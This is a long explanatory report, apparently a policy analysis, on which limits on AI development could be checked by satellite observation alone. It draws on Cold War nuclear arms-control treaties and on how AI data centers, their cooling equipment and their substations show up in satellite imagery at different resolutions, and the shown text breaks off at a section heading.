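# AI restrictions that remote observation alone could verify

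## What remote observation is, and when it can verify a limit

In arms control, remote observation means gathering evidence about another state's activities from outside its territory, mostly by satellite. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it to check limits on each other's nuclear missiles in the 1970s, when neither would let in the other's inspectors. Researchers have since proposed international limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). These would partly cover very large physical things: data centers, the cooling and power equipment around them, and the factories that make their chips. A state could perhaps check such limits by remote observation alone, without inspectors in the other country, special chips or access to anyone's records. How many limits it could verify this way depends on what a satellite can photograph and how much doubt its government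 will accept.

### Watching and judging

National technical means is the treaty term for the satellites and other sensors that a state runs itself to check another state's compliance without entering its territory. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a report for the US Congress, lists photographic satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance among them. Woolf adds that both powers would run these systems without any treaty because they also supply ordinary intelligence.

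Governments keep the performance of their own satellites secret, so most public evidence comes from commercial satellite imagery. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) describes how civilian imagery has improved. The first civilian earth-observation satellite, launched in 1972, had a resolution of 80 meters. A satellite launched in 1999 reached one meter, and the sharpest now reach about 30 centimeters. Glaser and Niemeyer think further improvements in resolution hardly matter. The newer gains are frequent passes, often several a day, and radar that works through most cloud.

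Treaties can make remote observation easier. In their 1972 agreements, the two powers promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and not to conceal forces in ways that would impede them. This promise, known in arms control as a non-interference clause, did not specify which activities would count as impeding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, applies the same rule to AI. Treaties can go further with cooperative measures, which are steps the observed state takes to aid remote checking. The 1991 START treaty, for example, required each side to leave certain weapons on display for a time so that the other's satellites could record them. A state that limits AI might declare where its data centers are, or leave their cooling equipment uncovered.

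Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* reserves "monitoring" for gathering relevant data and "verification" for a political-level judgment on whether a party is complying. Under that division, inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Woolf adds analysis as a step between the two. Suppose an agreement caps every data center at 100 megawatts. Photographing forty new cooling units is monitoring. Estimating that the units could serve a site of 90 to 130 megawatts is analysis. Deciding whether to accuse the other government based on that range is verification. A sharper photograph might narrow the range without settling that decision.

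### What "alone" rules out

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement by the cooperation each needs.

| Class | Cooperation needed | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Little or none from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
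| Access-dependent | Permission for inspectors to enter | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers |
| Hardware-dependent | Agreed rules on advanced chips | Chips that report their location, chips that report unauthorized use |

Remote observation alone covers only what sensors outside the country can record, such as visible light, heat and radar reflections. It excludes inspectors, chips that report their own activity, electricity meter readings and company records. It also excludes whistleblowers and customs ledgers. Those may well expose a secret data center, but no government can count on having them. Wasil and colleagues use the term "national technical means" more broadly than the arms control treaties did.

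This is a stricter standard than states have applied in practice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that the two nuclear powers checked some treaties with just satellites "and presumably spies". Governments would surely use every source they had on AI as well. This report uses the stricter standard because verifying a limit that meets it does not depend on luck with informants or on paperwork that the observed state could withhold.

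Published estimates of data centers do not meet that standard. The most detailed public ones come from Epoch AI, a research group whose database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026 (plausible range 30% to 79%). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group often learns of a site from a company announcement or a news story, studies satellite images of it, and searches local government databases for permits. In the United States, a data center with diesel backup generators normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators. The permit application often also includes blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name.

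Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a Chinese site, uses both satellite images and other sources. Images showed workers clearing land in October 2023 and buildings going up afterward. Analysts judged that a building had started operating from the colored streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images, and in one case from cars parked in front. But the expected opening date of one building comes from a local government notice, and the forecast for another uses a report that it can hold 100,000 AI chips. For a second site in the same region, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* states only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips, and the evidence that the campus serves large language models is the operator's own description.

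Without documents, an observer can still see the buildings and their cooling equipment and tell when the buildings were built, but would have to guess the chip model, the user and any plans for uncleared land. China published some information in these two cases. A government that meant to break an agreement might publish nothing, so the accuracy of open-source estimates doesn't reliably show what remote sensing alone would achieve.

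### Power, chips and computation

An AI data center is one or more neighboring buildings that house computers with chips specialized for AI. Developers use these centers to train models and then run the models for customers. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its output, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do that many. xAI used the equivalent of roughly 100,000 high-end chips working in parallel.

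Those chips have to exchange results constantly, so engineers pack them close together. One standard cabinet holds 72 of them on about half a square meter of floor and draws over 100 kilowatts, ten times as much as a typical cabinet in an ordinary data center. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that expels it has to stand outdoors or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it.

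IT power is the electrical power available to a site's computers, while facility power is the total the site can use, including cooling and other overhead. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical ratio of about 1.3, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power can draw about 130 megawatts in total. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is enough for about a million American homes.

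Because chips differ so much, computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, which Epoch AI sets at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Horinger, with 170 megawatts of IT power, has an estimated capacity of 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

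The computation that goes into a model follows from four quantities:

computation = IT power × operations per second per watt × running time × share of peak speed achieved

An analyst with satellite images can estimate the IT power. The operations per watt depend on the chips, and they differ even between Epoch AI's two Chinese sites. Horinger works out at about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Ulanqab at about 560. Running time and achieved speed depend on what the operators do indoors. A fifth factor, algorithmic efficiency, is how much capability a given amount of computation yields. When researchers find better training methods, the same capability needs less computation, so a limit on computation or power restrains less than it did when the agreement was signed.

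### Three tests for a limit

Remote observation can verify a limit if the restricted thing is visible from outside the country, if an observer can distinguish it from what the agreement permits, and if a violation becomes visible early enough for the other side to respond. A limit can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A biological weapons plant is visible, but an observer can't tell whether its fermenters are making beer, vaccines or a pathogen. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this example to explain why biotechnology is much harder to police than missiles.

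A fixed missile silo passes all three. It is a deep concrete shaft with a heavy lid, it can't be moved, and it has no civilian counterpart. Digging one takes long enough for satellites to pass over many times before a missile goes in. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, argues that satellites could provide an adequate picture of what each side had because nuclear systems were large and fixed. Satellites can verify a limit on silos, but not a limit on the number of warheads on the missile inside. The earlier SALT agreements counted launchers, while START needed inspectors to check the number of warheads.

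A cap on training computation, such as a rule that no developer may put more than 10²⁶ operations into one model, is among the most discussed limits on AI. Remote observation alone can't verify it because the restricted quantity, a running total of arithmetic inside a building, isn't visible from outside. Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week at its theoretical peak, or in three weeks at a third of that speed. During those weeks, its fans and heat would look much the same as if the same chips were training several smaller, permitted models or answering customers' questions.

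The cap also does badly on the other two tests. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite imagery as highly feasible for detecting the construction of data centers, chip factories and power plants, but unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. The largest AI sites may be an exception, since their dense cabinets need outdoor cooling that ordinary data centers can do without. Timing is a problem because once a training run is over, its owner can copy the finished model anywhere. Daley describes evidence that arrives after that as information rather than warning.

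Daley nevertheless argues that states could, for now, verify training computation, because a big run takes chips, power and coordination. But his scheme has operators keep tamper-evident records and gives a joint secretariat access to suspicious sites. A cap on computation may well be workable with those aids. Without them, an observer can verify only limits on whether an installation exists, how large it is, and how much power it could use.

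### How much doubt is acceptable

No limit passes these tests perfectly. Cloud, camouflage and error leave some doubt about every site, and nobody can prove that a country contains no hidden ones. The usual standard is therefore adequate verification, which means checking well enough to detect a violation that matters in time to respond. According to Woolf, US officials adopted this standard in the 1970s, and the Reagan administration replaced it with "effective" verification, which was also supposed to catch violations of no military importance. The two standards sounded much alike when officials defended treaties before the Senate. In 1988, Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, promised senators high confidence but expressly not perfect confidence.

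The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who studied four decades of negotiations over banning nuclear tests, argues that deciding which violations matter and how much confidence is enough is a political choice. As Daley summarizes her history, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, because instruments have detection limits and evasion has costs, but political actors choose a point within that range. Early in 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which seismographs could confuse with earthquakes.

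People who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also use real technical doubts against it. A state could in principle muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the test ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of it was reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences of being caught. Neither side's standard for verification followed from the physics. Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* finds that the dominant assumptions about verification in US policy have themselves hindered stable agreement on serious test restrictions. Trust, by contrast, lowers the standard. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that a new treaty on strategic warheads needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had any interest in evading it.

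The technical evidence still matters, because if satellites could miss half of all large data centers, no amount of goodwill would make a ban on them verifiable. But the political part of the judgment looks harder for AI than it was for missiles. Each superpower had hundreds of silos, and a few secret ones would not have changed the balance much. Nobody can yet say with confidence how large a hidden data center would have to be to matter. That depends on how much computation a dangerous model requires, which falls as algorithms become more efficient, so a site too small to worry about when the parties sign could be large enough a few years later.

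## What earlier treaties show about limits checked from a distance

Until the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated nuclear limits on the assumption that no foreign inspector would visit a missile base or a test site. They could therefore limit only what satellites, radars or seismographs could detect. That often wasn't what the two governments feared most, and much of the competition moved to whatever the limits didn't cover.

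### A ban on the tests that outsiders could detect

The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year was about underground nuclear tests. Foreign instruments could already detect explosions in the atmosphere or under water, because radioactive debris drifts across borders and sound travels thousands of kilometers through the sea. Only suspected underground tests required on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. Daley points out that the two sides still disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, so agreeing on five inspections might not have been enough.

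The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could check compliance from outside the other's territory, but both could go on developing warheads. According to an argument printed in The New York Review of Books, a government may have to win over domestic opponents of a partial agreement by doing most of what the agreement still permits. After 1963 the United States greatly accelerated its underground testing, which the treaty allowed. A government that accepted a freeze on large data centers might likewise have to promise skeptics more money for chip design.

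### Launchers instead of missiles and warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defenses, and a five-year Interim Agreement limited launchers for offensive missiles. According to a State Department account on Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the agreements followed intensive research into how to verify limits without access to the other side's territory.

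The first article of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build additional fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972. The text doesn't give the number of these launchers, but the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the frozen totals at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. A protocol allowed up to 710 American and 950 Soviet launch tubes on submarines.

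Satellites cannot see a missile stored in a warehouse or the warheads under its nose cone. The negotiators of the 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement therefore counted silos and submarine launch tubes, as a measure of how many missiles each side could fire at once. They also used silos to limit missile size. The United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with much heavier ones, but the two sides could not agree on what a heavy missile was. They did agree not to enlarge the dimensions of any silo by more than 10 to 15 percent. The agreement covered only "fixed" land-based launchers, so it did not limit mobile ones. The United States had proposed an explicit ban on mobile land-based launchers but withdrew it to get the agreement. It then declared on its own that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

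Article V, the non-interference clause, bans concealment but does not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. This worried the American delegation enough that it put on record the importance it attached to the clause for submarines that were fitting out or in their berths. A similar exception in an AI agreement would protect whatever practices data center builders followed when it was signed, so a state that wanted cooling equipment left in the open would need the agreement to require it explicitly.

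### What multiple warheads did to the launcher cap

A cap on launchers also caps warheads only while each missile carries one. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). One such missile releases several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, estimate the launchers and warheads for each year. Adding up their figures for land-based and submarine missiles, without bombers, gives these totals:

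| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1976 | 1,710 | 6,832 | 2,388 | 2,909 |
| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |

After 1972 the number of American launchers stayed the same, while the number of American warheads rose by 80 percent. The number of Soviet launchers rose by a sixth, because the 1972 agreement let Moscow finish the launchers it was already building and replace old silos with submarine tubes. The number of Soviet warheads tripled. Soviet silos fell from 1,547 to 1,398, but in 1986 the missiles in those silos carried 6,420 warheads.

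The launcher cap does not appear to have held warheads down. In March 1970, the State Department memorandum *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970) forecast that without an agreement, Soviet missiles could carry up to 4,600 warheads by the end of the decade. With the agreement in place, they carried about 6,000.

Putting multiple warheads on each missile also made striking first more attractive. An attacker aiming two warheads at each of America's 1,000 Minuteman silos would use up 2,000 single-warhead missiles to destroy 1,000, and end up worse off. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker would need only 200 missiles. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office also estimates that the Soviets would have needed a couple of hundred accurate missiles. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, disputes that American silos were ever as exposed as Washington feared, but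 that fear still led the United States to respond to the Soviet program with a massive buildup of its own.

Nobody outside the Soviet Union could count these warheads. For the end of 1980, the US Defense Department gave a Soviet total of 7,000, including bombs on aircraft, and Norris and colleagues give 7,480. The British defence secretary told Parliament that the figure was about 8,500, assuming every missile carried the largest load known for its type (Hansard, 1980). The highest estimate is more than a fifth above the lowest.

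### The limit that negotiators could have checked

Multiple warheads escaped limits only partly because satellites couldn't see them. Spiers agreed that nobody could verify a ban on deploying them without "highly intrusive" random inspections, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse. But a military does not rely on a weapon it has never tested, and radar can detect long-range missile tests. The memorandum therefore proposed banning the flight tests. To close loopholes, the ban would also cover maneuverable warheads and some kinds of decoy, and each side would announce its remaining launches in advance and keep them to agreed ranges.

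A test ban would stop nothing once both sides had finished testing, so this option would not stay open for long. The United States had begun testing in 1968, and by the time of the memorandum it had tested enough to deploy with confidence. The State Department thought Soviet testing was not yet that far along, but the Defense Department disagreed.

Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016) shows from American archives that the White House did not want a ban on multiple warheads. Nixon and Kissinger saw them as a way to regain nuclear superiority, and forbade their chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, to propose a freeze that included them. Later they attached on-site inspection to the American offer because they expected Moscow to turn it down. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

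The administration's defense of the agreement had some merit. *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), a set of talking points, argued that the agreement should be compared with having none, since Soviet factories were in full production and the United States could not compete in missile numbers until 1978. By that standard the silo freeze did achieve something, because the Soviet Union stopped digging new silos.

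A freeze on data centers would have the same weakness as the silo freeze. It would limit the number of buildings, but better chips and algorithms would raise what each building can do, much as extra warheads did for each silo. AI also has no equivalent of a missile flight test, because a developer can try out a new chip or training method indoors, with nothing for a radar or satellite to record.

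### Counting by type

The second SALT agreement, signed in June 1979, used counting rules to limit missiles with multiple warheads without anyone looking inside them (*SALT II Text*, 1979). If a side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even one that carried a single warhead. Launchers were counted the same way. Each side could have at most 820 launchers for land-based missiles of this kind, and at most 1,200 including those for submarine and air-launched missiles.

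The rule was deliberately unfair in doubtful cases. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like those for multiple-warhead missiles, so the treaty counted every silo in both fields as a multiple-warhead launcher.

Another rule barred both sides from flying or deploying an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than it had carried in tests by May 1, 1979. That limit was ten for the largest Soviet missile, and six and four for two smaller ones. The drafters also counted release maneuvers toward the limit, even if no warhead came off, so that engineers could not practice releasing twelve warheads from a missile that carried ten.

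At ten warheads each, 820 launchers give a ceiling of 8,200 warheads on these land-based missiles. An observer could work that out from silos and test flights alone. The ceiling was loose, about twice what Soviet land-based missiles carried in 1979, and Podvig describes the treaty's limits on multiple warheads as only moderate. Satellites also could not check the United States' pledge to deploy its Minuteman III with no more than three warheads, after testing it with seven.

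The treaty counted any airplane that looked like a heavy bomber as one unless it had visible features showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft built on a bomber design, and it promised to add such features to them within six months. An AI agreement could put the same burden of proof on data center owners. It could treat every data center above a certain cooling capacity as an AI site filled with the best chips available, unless the owner had made a change, visible by satellite, that ruled this out. Such a rule would overcount, as the one for Derazhnya did.

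Stored missiles remained a problem. *SALT II Text* sets no limit on how many missiles a side could own, but it bans storing spares at launch sites and developing systems for rapid reloading. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II*, an article attacking the treaty, correctly complained that nobody knew how many missiles the Soviet Union kept in underground buildings. Norris and colleagues think the Soviet military had practiced reloading some silos. But loading a big missile takes about half a day and a lot of heavy equipment, so spares mattered less than missiles already in place.

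The treaty also tightened the concealment rules of 1972. It banned silo shelters that impeded verification, and it let each side encrypt the radio data from its test flights unless this impeded verification. Each side therefore had to judge how much the other needed to know, and the United States later accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much.

The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments observed it until 1986 without on-site inspections (Morić and Korda, *Inspections Without Inspectors*, 2025). The paper also says that the SALT agreements provided for short-notice inspections, but the verification articles of both texts mention only national technical means. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed cutting missile warheads from about 7,500 to 5,000 on each side. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that this would require an agreed method for counting the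 warheads.

### Estimating the size of an explosion

Some limits concern a quantity that an observer has to estimate. In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Distant seismographs could easily record a test of that size, but they couldn't measure its yield directly. Analysts worked it out from the magnitude of the seismic waves, with a formula of roughly this form:

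magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the rock at and beneath the test site. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.2 in magnitude multiplies or divides the estimated yield by about 1.8, so a legal test of 150 kilotons could look like one of 280.

American analysts knew the constant best for their own test site in Nevada. The rock deep under that site weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so the Nevada formula made Soviet tests look bigger than they were. The US government corrected for the difference, but critics thought the correction was too small. In the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had "likely" exceeded the limit. Many seismologists answered that, with the right correction, the same records were consistent with compliance.

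The negotiators had expected some trouble of this kind and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed to exchange data on geology and past tests so that each side could calibrate its formula, but the exchange would happen only after ratification. The United States then put off ratification because it doubted it could verify the limit.

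In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Technicians ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. A protocol signed in 1990 gave both countries the right to make such measurements on site. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

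A cap on a data center's megawatts resembles the 150-kiloton limit more than the silo freeze, because the observer has to infer power from the equipment outside. States that wanted such a cap would benefit from agreeing on the formula and the tolerance, and exchanging calibration data, before the limit took effect. Joint technical work can come before a political agreement. Daley cites a group of scientists who developed and tested verification methods for a complete test ban before such a treaty existed, though that took two decades.

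### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide defensive missiles. Large radars take years to build, so a state that already had them could put up a forbidden nationwide defense fairly quickly.

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. The United States said it violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The photographs showed where the radar was, which way it faced, and that it closely resembled a known Soviet early-warning radar, but they couldn't prove what it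 was for. Soviet officials let a group from the US Congress visit in 1987. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

Satellites found this violation well before the radar could operate, and the radar never entered service. The treaty specified location and direction as well as purpose, which helped because a photograph can show the first two. Even so, six years passed between discovery and admission. An AI agreement that prohibited data centers above a certain size would be less open to this kind of dispute than one that prohibited data centers used for training.

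Finding a single radar the size of a large building is weak evidence about how much satellites miss, since nobody can count the violations that went unnoticed. Baker reports that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures, but for limits on American and Soviet missiles, those systems included on-site inspections. Some weaker systems missed major violations, especially where a state had built undeclared nuclear facilities.

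### Satellite checks after New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspectors checked compliance by choosing a missile and counting the warheads on it. Inspections had stopped by the time Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A few months before it expired, Morić and Korda, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed keeping its limits and checking them by satellite.

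The record of earlier arms treaties is strong evidence that satellites can count missile launchers. Digging one Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic meters of earth, which is hard to hide. In 2021, private analysts using satellite images found hundreds of new silos in northern China in two months. In January 2025, years after the last inspection under New START, the US State Department could still say "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits.

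Warheads are harder to verify, and the proposal relies on cooperative measures for them. The simplest option is a counting rule that assigns each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Alternatively, one side could pick a silo and a short time window, and the other would open the silo and take the cover off the missile's nose while a satellite passed overhead. Analysts could then count the objects on top, but they could not tell warheads from decoys, so the count would only give a maximum number of warheads.

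Image resolution matters more for checking whether a launcher holds a missile than for finding construction sites. In a commercial satellite image with 30-centimeter resolution, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps in a submarine's open tubes were missile canisters or water seals. American spy satellites can resolve about 10 centimeters, which became public in 2019 when President Trump posted one of their images. A state could also mislead observers, for example by putting an inflatable dummy in an empty silo. Loading a missile takes roughly twelve hours, so a state could do it between satellite passes unless the passes were more frequent than that.

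Morić and Korda expect satellite checks to catch less at first than inspectors would, but to improve as analysts learn the other side's routines. They think that with full cooperation the result could be as transparent as New START. That is optimistic, since opening silos on request requires a good deal of goodwill, and the proposal exists because the two governments had too little of it to let inspectors in.

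Neither government is known to have adopted the plan. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for another year, but his offer did not include this way of checking them. Russia's main stated objection to a successor treaty was on-site inspection, but a proposal without it has not yet led to a treaty.

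## How an AI data center is recognized in satellite images

Satellites could count missile silos partly because no civilian structure looks like one. A data center, however, looks like a warehouse, since both are big buildings with flat roofs. Analysts tell the two apart mainly by the equipment outside, so identification depends heavily on how sharp the image is.

### What an image shows at each resolution

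An image's resolution is the length of ground that one side of a pixel covers. Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, has a resolution of 10 meters, and anyone can download its images for free. xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, occupies about 0.39 square kilometers, or 3,900 Sentinel-2 pixels. Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana occupies 11 square kilometers, or 110,000 pixels. Epoch AI measured both sites by tracing the edge of the cleared land in Sentinel-2 images, with some help from published plans.

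Cooling equipment is much smaller. The fans on Google's cooling towers in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 meters across, about half the width of a Sentinel-2 pixel. The table uses one of these fans for scale. The table's prices are the lowest and highest minimum orders for a new color image, before surcharges, from the price lists of two resellers, LandInfo (2026) and SkyFi (*Pricing*, 2025).

| Resolution | Pixels across a 5.5-meter fan | What an analyst can make out | Price of a new image |
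|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Less than 1 | Cleared land, roads, large buildings, roofs | Free |
| 50 cm | 11 | Cooling units, generators, substations | $300 to $2,125 |
| 30 cm | 18 | Often the number of fans on each cooling unit | $750 to $3,250 |

The price ranges are wide mostly because some satellite operators have a minimum order of 25 square kilometers and others 100. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* calls recent sharp images "often prohibitively expensive", which may be true for a volunteer or a local newspaper, but they are cheap for a government. A new 30-centimeter image every month of each of the 75 sites Epoch AI tracked in August 2026 would cost between $0.7 million and $2.9 million a year.

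Some published close-ups of data centers are sharper than any image a foreign government could buy. Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each cooling unit in a close-up of the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI are developing. The picture came from Vexcel, which photographs the ground from aircraft, and neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other photograph its territory that way. The Federation of American Scientists finds that small fans like these are generally distinct only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimeters. The best spy satellites can probably photograph them clearly enough, since the American ones have a resolution of about 10 centimeters, but outsiders can't test that.

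### Clouds and gaps between passes

Ordinary optical satellites can't see through clouds, which cover about 55 percent of the world's land on average, according to more than nine years of satellite data (King, Platnick and colleagues, 2013, *Spatial and Temporal Distribution of Clouds Observed by MODIS*). *Cloud probability distribution of typical urban agglomerations in China*, by Ling, Liu and colleagues, measured how often Sentinel-2 photographed cloud instead of ground in nine Chinese regions between 2020 and 2022. The share was 51 percent around Chengdu and Chongqing and 38 percent in the northeast.

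Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the equator every five days and over middle latitudes every two to three days, according to ESA's *Sentinel-2 Mission Guide*. Even at five-day intervals, an analyst watching a site near Chengdu gets six passes a month. If each pass had an independent 50.7 percent chance of being lost to cloud, all six would be lost in fewer than 2 percent of months (0.507⁶ ≈ 0.017). Cloudy days cluster, so the true figure is higher. Still, losing one month of images matters little when a building takes a year or more to put up.

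Commercial satellites can return much more often. Maxar's *Satellite Imagery* advertises up to 15 visits a day for its newest group of satellites, and EOS Data Analytics' *High-resolution Imagery Price List* gives the same figure for a competitor's satellites with 35-centimeter resolution. Somebody still has to order a picture for one of those visits. A standard order from LandInfo also allows clouds over as much as 15 percent of the image, and they could hide the cooling equipment. Radar can image through clouds, and SkyFi sells radar images with 25-centimeter resolution of a five-by-five-kilometer area for $3,250. But the Federation of American Scientists lists radar's usefulness for tracking data centers as a subject for future research.

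### Cooling units, generators and a substation

The main building of an AI data center is usually the largest in the area and has a white or pale roof to reflect sunlight. Many warehouses also fit that description. If an analyst can see only trucks and loading bays around the edges, the building is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by looking for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

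Two types of outdoor cooling equipment are common. Cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water, are large rectangular blocks with a few wide, round fan openings that can look like dark holes from above. Air-cooled chillers, which blow outside air over refrigerant coils, are smaller and look like shipping containers with a grid of small fans on top. Colossus has both. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, but a site that uses them typically needs cooling towers outside.

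Even experienced analysts confuse these types of cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and noticed only because the resulting power estimate was unrealistic for a building of that size. The mistake would have mattered a great deal for verifying a limit on power, though it didn't affect the identification of the site as a data center.

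Backup generators, which usually burn diesel, are long, thin boxes in evenly spaced rows beside the building. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top, and their exhaust stacks may be visible. This clue is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak power. Some sites also have gas turbines as a main power source, while others get power from a plant many kilometers away.

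A substation converts high-voltage power from the grid to a voltage the site can use. In the United States it normally looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames, boxes and cables. In China the equipment is often inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out. Substations in the United Arab Emirates may also be indoors, to protect them from the heat. The power facility beside one data center site in Ajman has an ordinary white roof. An analyst trained only on American sites could easily miss a substation inside a building.

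Hospitals also have backup generators, steelworks have substations, and refrigerated warehouses have rooftop fans, so none of these features is unusual on its own. A substation next to a data center may also serve other customers.

Analysts disagree about how easily the combination lets them find data centers. Epoch AI thinks large ones are easy to discover because their chillers are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large ones may look too generic to find without already knowing where they are. These positions are closer than they sound, because Epoch AI usually has some information about where to look. It found one group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi after The New York Times reported that they were in Madison County. Its analysts looked for freshly cleared land there, then matched the buildings to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.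 This shows that they can confirm a candidate within a county, which is much easier than searching a country. Neither group reports a blind test in which analysts sort unlabeled images of data centers, warehouses and factories, so the method's error rate is unknown.

### From bare ground to a working site

A data center goes through a fairly regular sequence as it goes up. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages:

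1. Site clearing
2. Planning of the data halls, the rooms for the computers
3. Foundations
4. Steel frame
5. Roof
6. Cladding
7. Cooling equipment and substations
8. Commissioning, when engineers test the systems and start them up

Most stages of construction change a large patch of ground, so free Sentinel-2 images are often enough to follow them. An analyst needs sharper images mainly for the cooling and power equipment. Satellite images can show the inside of the building only before the roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the foundations might show where the rows of computer cabinets will go, and so roughly how many will fit. This could be valuable, but the Federation didn't test it at either of the sites it studied.

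A data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing at Google's Omaha site to November 2021 and the start of operation in the first building to April 2024. Among the sites Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Satellites can therefore photograph a site many times while it is being built. The images can also show when work stops, as it did on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

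A finished site changes much less. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are there, but not what the computers are doing. The streaks from spinning fans that revealed the Horinger site show that the cooling is running, and thermal sensors may provide more information. Construction and operation can also overlap. In October 2025, Colossus was already running, but the Federation of American Scientists saw what were probably mobile containers in an unpaved lot beside it and took them as a sign of further construction.

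### What images of Ajman showed

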